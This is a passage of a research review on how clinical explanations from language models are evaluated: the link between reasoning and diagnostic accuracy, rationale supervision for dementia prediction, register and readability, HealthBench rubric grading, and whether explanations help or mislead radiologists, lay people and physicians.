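Even the specialists' diagnoses were not always a reliable standard. Senior doctors re-examined 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the panel. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when measured against the senior doctors' diagnoses. The senior doctors had seen the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and the cases were unusual. But whenever a panel was wrong, a model that gave the right diagnosis and good reasons would have lost marks for both its diagnosis and its reasoning.

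The human scores in *CLExEval* show a weaker link. Justification depth correlated with diagnostic precision at 0.69, and communication at 0.48. Even the 0.69 may overstate the link, because a diagnosis had to be well justified to get full marks for precision.

Reasoning can also be useful when the final diagnosis is wrong, because a doctor might notice the right one in it. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning for 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT-o1's. Ajmal M. and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the model failed to use. However, the prompt asked for several candidate diagnoses, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one by chance.

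Comparisons between models also suggest that the two scores measure different things. On MedThink-Bench, o3 answered the most questions correctly (69.2%), but the experts gave the highest reasoning score to MedGemma-27B, which answered 38.4% correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to right and wrong answers both resting on a mixture of sound and faulty steps, which Hother also found. The scoring may be another reason, since a model that gives brief explanations will leave out steps it would have got right.

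*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converts models' diagnostic reasoning into diagrams of linked findings and conclusions. Two models' diagrams were about as similar when both diagnoses were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484), so their similarity gave almost no indication of whether the diagnoses were correct.

One way to judge reasoning separately from diagnostic accuracy is to compare texts with the same outcome. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), physicians rated reasoning from two methods on cases that both had diagnosed correctly and on cases that both had got wrong, so a difference in ratings can't come from one method being right more often. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends separate scores for explanation, alternative diagnoses, treatment, risk and safety, among other qualities, instead of one measure of accuracy.

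### Good rationales that were poor training data

Rationales that physicians rate highly are not necessarily good for training a model. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found that training on rationales an expert rated highly made a model's predictions worse.

The task was to predict whether a person would develop dementia within five years, based on their health record. GPT-5.4 was given each training record and the actual outcome, and wrote a short rationale connecting them, whereas STaR mostly keeps rationales that a model wrote without being given the answer. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, either on the outcomes alone or on a rationale followed by the outcome.

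ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who developed dementia than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Across all training and sampling settings, models trained on outcomes alone averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.734. Those that wrote a free-form rationale first averaged 0.604, and those that wrote one in three fixed steps averaged 0.592. More training data widened the gap.

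A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales on four qualities, including biomedical correctness and fidelity to the record. The averages ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, presumably out of 10. These ratings are one person's opinion, and the paper doesn't report the sample size. Still, the expert found no sign of invented symptoms or diagnoses, an obvious possible explanation for the poor results.

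The rationales could be accurate and still unhelpful for prediction, because they describe risk factors that many people share. Suppose that 20% of the people in the data later develop dementia, and that 60% of them have high blood pressure, compared with 55% of the rest. A rationale that cites a patient's high blood pressure is medically reasonable, but that fact raises the patient's estimated risk only from 20% to about 21%. A doctor who reads one rationale at a time can judge whether it is true and fits the patient, but not whether it helps to tell patients apart, which is what its value as training data depends on.

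The models' mistakes fit this explanation. The best model that began with a free-form rationale wrongly predicted dementia for 86 of the same 853 people, compared with 26 for the best model trained on outcomes alone. The rationale-writing model often treated smoking, high body weight and slightly weak test results as enough to predict dementia. It also missed some people with several relevant conditions because their records did not mention dementia itself.

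The order of rationale and prediction mattered too. When Su and colleagues put the same free-form rationales after the outcome, ROC-AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.814 for one model and from 0.676 to 0.788 for the other, both slightly above the results for outcomes alone. The results suggest that a model that writes the rationale first must imitate an explanation by someone who already knew the outcome, then base its prediction on that imitation. Putting the prediction first avoids this problem, but then the rationale can't have influenced the prediction it explains.

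Rationales of the same kind seemed to help when included in the prompt. Five worked examples raised average ROC-AUC from 0.563 to 0.648 without further training. The researchers did not compare these with examples that gave only the record and the outcome, so the improvement may not have come from the rationales.

These results concern two fairly small models and mainly one disease, though a smaller test on heart disease and stroke found a difference in the same direction (0.669 for outcomes alone and 0.632 with the rationale first). They are directly relevant to the infertility study, because Liu and colleagues wanted to produce reasoning for training medical models, and DeepSeek-R1 also had the doctors' plan before it wrote its reasoning. The physicians' scores show which texts they judged medically better, but researchers would have to train models on the texts and compare the results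 to find out which make better training data.

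## Whether an explanation suits its reader

A rationale that satisfies a physician may be of no use to the patient it concerns. Register (vocabulary, tone and level of detail) needs its own criterion because a text can be true, complete and well organised but still not suit its reader.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) defines register more narrowly, as a style of vocabulary and sentence structure that can change while the meaning stays the same. One of its examples is a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure. The table gives the paper's wording of the question for three settings, each with an answer in the same style. The answers are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

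| Setting | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure? | The most common cause is left-sided heart failure, which raises pressure in the pulmonary circulation. |
| Clinical note | Most common etiology R-sided HF? | L-sided HF (↑ pulm pressure). |
| Patient | My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it? | Usually the left side of the heart weakens first. Blood then backs up into the lungs, and the right side wears out from having to push harder. |

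All three answers are correct. Swapping "left" and "right" in the patient's version would make it false, but its wording would suit a patient just as well. Clarity depends on the reader. A cardiologist would find the clinical note clear, while the patient's family might not know what "HF" means.

Writing for a different reader usually changes what a text includes as well as how it is worded. The patient's version of the answer, for example, has to explain what happens to the blood, which a cardiologist already knows. A rater who judges register is therefore partly judging content. The laypeople who rated Med-PaLM's answers judged relevance and helpfulness, which depend only partly on register.

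### Guessing the intended reader

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could adapt an explanation to a reader's education. GPT-4 wrote about 30,000 "why" questions, such as why countries have flags. The researchers and crowdworkers then removed duplicates and questions that were invalid or too specialised, which left 13,392. GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each, one for a reader with an elementary-school education, one for a reader with a high-school education and one for a reader with a PhD in the subject.

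The first human study used 400 of the questions. The participants, recruited through Prolific, lived in the United States and had at least finished high school. They took the role of an educator, though they were not screened for teaching experience. Each participant read five explanations without knowing the intended readers, and decided whether each one suited elementary school, high school or graduate school. Three people judged each explanation, and the study used the majority verdict.

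Raters identified the intended education level for about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with the third or so expected from random guessing. They assigned most of the explanations to the high-school level. GPT-4's explanations also resembled its high-school ones when the prompt gave no level.

Single words often determined the reading level that raters assigned to an explanation. GPT-4's explanation of blood types for elementary readers mentioned molecules and antigens, and raters placed it at high-school level. Its high-school explanation of why the brain is folded used the anatomical terms "sulci" and "gyri", and raters placed it at graduate level. Raters also placed some explanations below their intended level. They thought a high-school explanation of why the sun rises in the east was simple enough for elementary school.

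Joshi and colleagues suspect that some questions lead GPT-4 to write closer to the level at which people usually ask them. The explanations that raters reclassified from a higher level to elementary tended to answer questions like those on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers.

For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 questions at each of the three levels. The elementary explanations came from that forum, the high-school ones from blogs and general websites, and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. Raters matched 95 of the 120 explanations (79%) to the intended level. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 71% to 85%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from GPT-4.

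The way the researchers chose the human texts may explain part of their difference from GPT-4's. Two researchers searched separately and then agreed on the best candidate, whereas GPT-4 had one attempt. Passages from research papers are also recognizable by their style, whatever their subject. GPT-4's prompt told it to leave out ornamental words because it had been adding phrases such as "playing in the park" for elementary readers. Such phrases are part of register, so without them raters had fewer clues to the intended reader. The study compares selected human texts with unselected model texts, and it doesn't show how well people would write for a given reader.

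### Learners judge what is new to them

In the second study, participants judged explanations for themselves instead of for an imagined pupil. There were four groups of adults: people with no formal qualifications, people with a high-school education, and people with graduate degrees in physics or psychology. The procedure was as follows:

1. The participant reads an explanation at a randomly chosen level and reports whether it introduces a concept they didn't know.
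2. If it doesn't, they move to the explanation one level up.
3. If it does, they report whether it connects the concept to something they already know. If so, the explanation counts as informative. If not, they move one level down.

Five people in each group answered each of 40 questions, which gave 200 responses per group. The researchers then repeated the study with the explanations from the web.

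New information here meant new to the reader, not just missing from the question and answer, as in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues.

On average, the web explanations were 20% more informative than GPT-4's in relative terms. The paper's abstract describes GPT-4's explanations as 20% less suited to readers' needs, but if the web explanations scored 20% higher, GPT-4's scored about 17% lower. The gap might have been larger with typical GPT-4 explanations, since this study used only those that raters in the first study had judged to be at the intended level.

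People with more education found GPT-4's explanations informative less often. Physics graduates found its graduate-level explanations informative for only 19% of the questions, perhaps partly because they already knew the answers. One psychology graduate described an explanation of why we sleep, which covered memory and the removal of waste from the brain, as common knowledge.

The test also didn't match GPT-4's instructions. For graduate readers, the prompt asked for an explanation they could use to check information or teach a class. An explanation could do both without containing anything new, but the study would still count it as uninformative. This may have lowered GPT-4's scores for graduates in particular, because the researchers chose the web texts without that instruction.

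Education is a rough guide to what someone needs from an explanation. The physics group was open to people with any degree in natural sciences, so it may have included biologists. The people with no formal qualifications had each completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of 98% or more. They were probably more practised readers than most adults who left school early. One of them already knew from psychology videos that yawning is linked to empathy.

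Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that sorting real readers into three levels is a simplification. They also note that a learner could normally ask a follow-up question, which neither study allowed. The version of GPT-4 used dates from 2023, so the percentages can't be used to judge current models.

### Why readability formulas missed the difference

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features that a computer can count. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means an easier text:

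score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Joshi and colleagues calculated it for GPT-4's explanations of all 13,392 questions.

| Intended level | Sentences | Words per sentence | Reading Ease | School level for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 4.6 | 18.4 | 53.8 | Grades 10–12 |
| High school | 7.1 | 19.2 | 45.5 | College |
| Graduate | 8.5 | 20.0 | 34.7 | College |

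The averages are in the right order, and the differences between levels are statistically significant. But when the researchers converted the scores to school grades, most of the explanations fell between high school and college. They call this "interpretation collapse" and see it as a sign that GPT-4 had not really adapted its explanations.

Both the formula and its grade bands contribute to the problem. The college band runs from 30 to 50, so two averages almost 11 points apart get the same label. Scores within each level also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen graduate explanation would score as easier than a randomly chosen high-school one about 30% of the time.

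Subject matter accounts for some of this variation. GPT-4's elementary explanations in the humanities and social sciences (average score 47.9) were harder to read, according to the formula, than its high-school explanations in science and technology (53.3).

GPT-4 adapted its explanations for more educated readers mainly by making them longer, but the Reading Ease formula does not account for total length. Raters in the first study seem to have noticed the added length, since their verdicts were more closely associated with estimated reading time (a correlation ratio of 0.51) than with Reading Ease (0.43).

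The formula also doesn't measure whether a reader knows a word. The sentence "The gyri and sulci fit more cells in the skull" has ten words and 12 syllables, so it scores about 95, which is fifth-grade level, although few adults know what gyri are. Clinical notes would cause similar problems because they use short fragments and abbreviations. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to rate readability, as some have done with lawyers.

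### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how models respond in 5,000 realistic health conversations. The users in these conversations include both patients and professionals, and one of the benchmark's seven themes is "expertise-tailored communication". *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes this theme as checking whether the model adjusts its language and depth to a layperson or a health professional.

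According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria. Each criterion describes something a response should include or avoid. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives the example of avoiding technical jargon.

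A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the response and decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

*Federation of Agents* (2025) explains that the final result is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

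A theme is a group of conversations, and an axis is a type of criterion. The score for the expertise-tailored communication theme therefore includes every criterion in that theme's conversations, even those about medical accuracy. The communication quality axis is closer to register, since it covers length, level of detail and similar criteria across all the conversations.

*MedPsy* (2026) reports HealthBench results by theme for a medical model with 4 billion parameters. The model scored 79.3% on expertise-tailored communication, compared with 74.0% overall and 63.7% on response depth. On a harder subset of conversations, its score for tailoring fell to 55.3%. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are 59.8% overall for o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o, because *MedPsy* used a different grader, CompassJudger-2-32B. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, no systematic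 study has measured how much HealthBench scores depend on the grader.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians using macro-F1, which averages an accuracy score for "met" and one for "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707. Both checks used 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so they don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the far more numerous criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

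The physicians used as the standard also disagreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked for the sources of this disagreement on the same general criteria but left about 82% of the variation unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments.

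A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the tasks come from clinicians' work, and at least three physicians reviewed each example. Because the users are clinicians, models have fewer occasions to adapt to a lay reader.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored higher on a benchmark than doctors who had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 is also the benchmark's recommended grader, so it could favour answers written in its own style. A detailed rubric reduces this risk, but less for criteria about communication than for criteria about facts.

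### Professionalism as rated by radiologists

Professionalism is the closest criterion to register in many medical rubrics, but researchers often combine it with clarity in a single score, as in the Kenyan study and *CLExEval*. A patient letter full of correct medical terms would be professional but unclear, and a combined score could not show both.

In *Lingshu* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), two board-certified radiologists rated diagnoses and medical reports by three models without knowing which model had written each one. The models were GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Lingshu-Med, which the researchers had trained to read medical images and text. The radiologists gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance, actionability, safety, completeness, clarity and professionalism.

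Lingshu-Med came first on all six criteria for both tasks, with a larger lead on reports. Because it always came first, the result can't show whether the radiologists judged professionalism separately or let a good overall impression raise every score. A report that is accurate but badly phrased, or well phrased but wrong, would be a better test of this.

Familiar style may have helped Lingshu-Med, whose training data included many real reports that radiologists wrote for one another. The automatic scores in the same study also seem sensitive to style. Larger models sometimes scored lower on reports than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suggest this was because their wording was more elaborate and varied. Conventional wording helps radiologists locate findings quickly. The ratings don't show whether a patient could follow the same report.

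### A rubric for register itself

Mishra and colleagues needed texts that differed only in register. They took 500 medical exam questions and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet chat. Two other language models checked samples of the rewrites with nine yes-or-no questions under four headings.

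| Heading | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Content preservation | The rewrite keeps the topic and central claim and adds no facts |
| Factual fidelity | A right answer stays right, a wrong answer stays wrong, and no new hedges appear |
| Register authenticity | Tone, vocabulary and syntax fit, and a native reader of the register would believe that one of their own wrote the text |
| Fluency | The text is coherent by the standards of its register and doesn't sound forced |

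The rubric has a rule about wrong answers because the study was about detecting errors, and without an example to follow, the rewriting model silently corrected them. Under the rule against hedges, "please check with your doctor" is a fault. The phrase could be good advice in a real reply to a patient, so that rule would need to change before anyone used the rubric on explanations for patients.

The two judges gave the same answer more than 92% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31 to 0.49 because nearly all the answers were yes. They differed most on whether rewrites of wrong answers had kept their meaning. In a later round with a stricter threshold for fidelity, GPT-5 Nano rejected 120 of 300 such rewrites and Grok 4.3 rejected one. The choice of judge hardly changed the study's main probe results, but it greatly changed the estimate of how often a change of register distorts the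 meaning.

The question about native readers was also put to language models, though a patient or a nurse could answer it with more authority, at least for their own register.

### When plain wording and precision conflict

One exam question described a 62-year-old with worsening pain in the finger joints. The right diagnosis was osteoarthritis, in which cartilage breaks down. The wrong answer, rewritten for a patient, gave the cause as the immune system attacking the cartilage. People often describe rheumatoid arthritis, a different disease, this way, but the description is imprecise because the immune system mainly attacks the lining of the joint. The rewritten answer is friendly and easy to understand, and a patient would have no reason to doubt it.

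A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, rated this answer as certainly correct. Mishra and colleagues examined eight of the most confident errors in each register for one model. Five of the eight involved accepting a plausible wrong answer in each of the patient and chat registers, compared with two in each of the textbook and clinical-note registers. They suggest that informal wording makes wrong answers sound more natural. The counts are tiny and concern a classifier, so researchers still need to test whether plain wording also hides errors from people.

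*RECAP* (2025) found a trade-off between communication quality and accuracy on HealthBench. Its method has a model reason about a patient's emotions before replying. With a 20-billion-parameter model, communication quality scores rose by 27% and the overall score by 11%. Accuracy fell for every model tested, but the overall scores did not reveal this. The underlying models were the same with and without the method, so the authors attribute the fall to a change in what the replies emphasised, not to a lack of knowledge.

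An overall score can hide such a loss because HealthBench adds together points for facts and wording. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. An invented rubric gives 7 points for stating that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for listing the warning signs of bleeding, and −4 for unexplained jargon. A complete answer full of jargon scores (7 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.60. A plain answer that omits the warning signs scores higher, at 7 / 10 = 0.70.

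If the warning signs were worth 6 points, the complete answer would score higher, at 9/13 (0.69) against 7/13 (0.54). The weights therefore determine which answer is rated better. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians set its weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which gives medical facts a firmer basis, but guidelines for treating a disease are less likely to specify how many points to deduct for jargon.

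Another difficulty arises when one criterion combines two requirements. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) argues that having a physician write a rubric may ensure that it is clinically correct, but not that it measures what it should. The paper tests the effect of splitting a combined criterion into equal parts and changing nothing else. For example, a 6-point criterion might require the answer to explain in plain language that two drugs can cause bleeding. An answer that gives the warning in technical terms would score 0, the same as one with no warning. If the warning and the plain wording were worth 3 points each, that answer would score 3.

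## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A well-rated explanation can still lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of radiologists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues call the first appropriate AI reliance and the second appropriate self-reliance. Average accuracy mixes the two, so it can rise while doctors get worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

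Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses in each of 100 cases, with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. The table gives invented counts for the same advice, first without and then with an explanation.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 60, then 72 (correct) | 20, then 8 (help missed) |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 8, then 14 (misled) | 12, then 6 (mistake caught) |

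The explanation raises the doctor's accuracy from 72% to 78%, but the doctor catches 30% of the AI's mistakes instead of 60%. If the AI were right half the time and the doctor behaved the same way, the explanation would lower the doctor's accuracy from 67.5% to 60%.

In real diagnosis, where there can be more than two possible diseases, a doctor can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and still choose another wrong one. A doctor can also agree with the AI without having followed its advice. Researchers can tell the difference only if the doctor also gives an answer before seeing the advice, as in the before-and-after tests with lay readers.

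### Radiologists and three formats of advice

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which included a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the advice came from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, so the advice's error rates are out of date. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups.

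| Group | Radiologists | What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | Nothing | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | One diagnosis with few or no reasons | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | Five diagnoses, likeliest first, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
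| Step by step | 23 | One diagnosis with detailed reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists with step-by-step explanations also scored 7.2 points higher than those with the standard output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those with the list (3.2 to 16.3).

The names of the formats are a little misleading. The paper describes the standard output as a diagnosis without an explanation, but it averaged 63 words, and the published example includes reasons. The step-by-step texts, which the paper calls chain-of-thought explanations, averaged 189 words, but the published example states the diagnosis before the reasons. The experiment therefore compared short answers with longer ones more than it compared answers without reasons to answers with them.

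Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, they counted matches with the first item.

| GPT-4's advice | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
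| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, even though the right one was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others. In one case, a woman with a painful blind eye and liver tumours had melanoma of the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, first and left out melanoma, while the step-by-step text for the same patient named melanoma.

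Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the standard output. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard output. In a statement, LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers can create misplaced confidence, but these figures don't show that.

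The radiologists also seem to have paid limited attention to whether the reasoning was sound. With step-by-step texts, they agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). Many may have reached the diagnosis by themselves, but the study can't confirm this because it has no answers from before they saw the advice. The figures for incorrect advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not always the same across formats.

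### Better explanations or better advice

GPT-4 gave one more correct diagnosis in the step-by-step format than in the standard format, and three more than it put first on the list. Each case is worth five points of a radiologist's score, so one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points by which the step-by-step group outscored the standard group.

After the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step texts as with the standard output (1.1 to 2.5), and 2.8 times as high as with the list (1.9 to 4.0).

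The second check used only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step texts, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard output, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. These percentages are consistent with only eight cases. Radiologists without AI already scored 77.6% on these cases, which left little room for any format to help. Comparing formats that were equally correct avoids the first check's dependence on a statistical model, but it uses less of the data and leaves very few cases.

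Another adjustment, for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, reduced the step-by-step group's lead over the group without AI from 12.2 points to 4.6 (1.0 to 8.1). This adjustment may be too strict, because an explanation could work by making doctors spend longer on a case.

### Lay people and physicians judge skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people with much less relevant expertise. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). The AI was right about ten of the 12.

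In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Most of the images showed one of four diseases, and the AI was correct about 79% of the time. Neither group received information about the patient.

The researchers randomly assigned everyone to see the AI's diagnosis in one of four formats. The first gave only a prediction and a confidence level. The others added a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, pictures of similar cases, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Some participants made one decision before they saw the AI's advice and another afterwards. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the first diagnosis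 they listed.

| Format | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) |
| Heatmap | +5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) |
| Similar cases | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) |
| Written explanation | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) |

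Written explanations gave lay people the largest gain on average, but also the largest loss when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same however accurate the AI was, adding a written explanation to a bare prediction would help lay people on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

After adjustment for age and other differences, lay people who saw the AI's predictions with written explanations did 5.1 points better than those who saw only its predictions when the AI was right (−2.4 to 12.6) and 6.2 points worse when it was wrong (−13.7 to 1.3). Each of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the gap between performance when the AI was right and when it was wrong was wider with written explanations, by 11.3 points (1.0 to 21.6), which suggests that people relied on the AI more.

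Across all formats, the AI raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points (9.1 to 13.2) but on melanomas by only 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.3). Most of the gain in average accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms rather than fewer missed melanomas, which are the more dangerous mistake.

A separate image classifier made the diagnoses. GPT-4V received each one with an instruction to explain the reason for it briefly, listing only features it was certain of. Its explanations couldn't describe how the classifier had reached its answer, and they justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

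### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

On average, physicians gained least from written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, where they did 8.1 points worse with written explanations than with predictions alone, but the interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) correctly notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

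When the AI was right, physicians' accuracy improved by 10.0 points less with written explanations than with bare predictions (22.1 less to 2.1 more). When the AI was wrong, the change in accuracy was 2.8 points better with written explanations (9.3 worse to 14.9 better). Both ranges include zero, so it remains unclear whether written explanations helped or hurt in either case.

Wrong advice from the AI changed physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. However, only 11.5% of the physicians' diagnoses were right before they saw the advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered it. Lay people started at about 70% on a choice between two options, so their accuracy could fall much further. Counting how often physicians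 adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists, would be a better test of resistance.

A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, has a similar problem. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only about images that the AI had also got right. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (0.4 to 13.0). But the label partly measures skill. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly would get two images wrong about 78% of the time without looking at the AI's advice, and so could count as deferential.

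The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right for about 79% of the images, but with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. This caution protects physicians against wrong advice but also makes them miss correct advice, which is also a failure of appropriate reliance.

Written explanations may have helped the physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. The 0.49 estimate is very imprecise, because its p-value (.010) implies a sample of only about 26 physicians. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a less reliable indicator of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

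### Whether doctors should decide first

Other participants saw the AI's advice before making any decision, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that this order made even physicians defer more to the AI, especially when they had written explanations. Deference rose by 19 points among physicians with written explanations, but the paper's supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders in any format.

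Final accuracy hardly depended on whether people decided before or after seeing the advice. Physicians who decided first were 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the advice first (9.1 less to 5.0 more), and lay people who decided first were 0.5 points more accurate (1.7 less to 2.6 more).

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they do some independent thinking. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped most when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis. Clinicians who decide first may find it easier to notice an AI's mistakes, but also easier to dismiss its good suggestions.

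### Why the two experiments differ

The two results conflict less than the headline findings suggest, because their intervals overlap. Longer explanations raised radiologists' accuracy by between 0.3 and 14.2 points compared with short answers. Written explanations changed physicians' accuracy by between −20.7 and 4.4 points compared with predictions alone. A benefit of one to four points would fit both results.

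If the difference is real, expertise may be one reason. The radiologists worked within their own specialty, while the primary care physicians judged skin diseases they could rarely identify unaided. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with AI explanations than with a plain AI. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a Korean study in which well-written but wrong explanations swayed readers working outside their subspecialty, while subspecialists resisted them.

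The effect of expertise is hard to separate from the effect of the task, though. The radiology cases included a written history, so a doctor could compare the AI's reasoning with the patient's symptoms. The skin cases had only an image, and a claim about an irregular border may be hard to check by looking. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that explanations helped students with written logic questions but not with visual patterns.

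The explanations were also produced differently. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 diagnosed the cases itself, and asking it to reason step by step may have improved its answers. The share of wrong advice ranged from 20% for step-by-step texts to 35% for the first item on the list, so part of a format's benefit could come from the quality of its advice. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V justified whatever label it was given, so the share of wrong advice was the same for every format, at 17% for lay people and about 21% for physicians.

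An experiment could separate these causes by giving doctors with different expertise the same cases and diagnoses and varying only the explanation. Each doctor would also need to see more wrong diagnoses than the two or three that physicians typically saw in the skin study.

### Ratings of explanations and their effect on decisions

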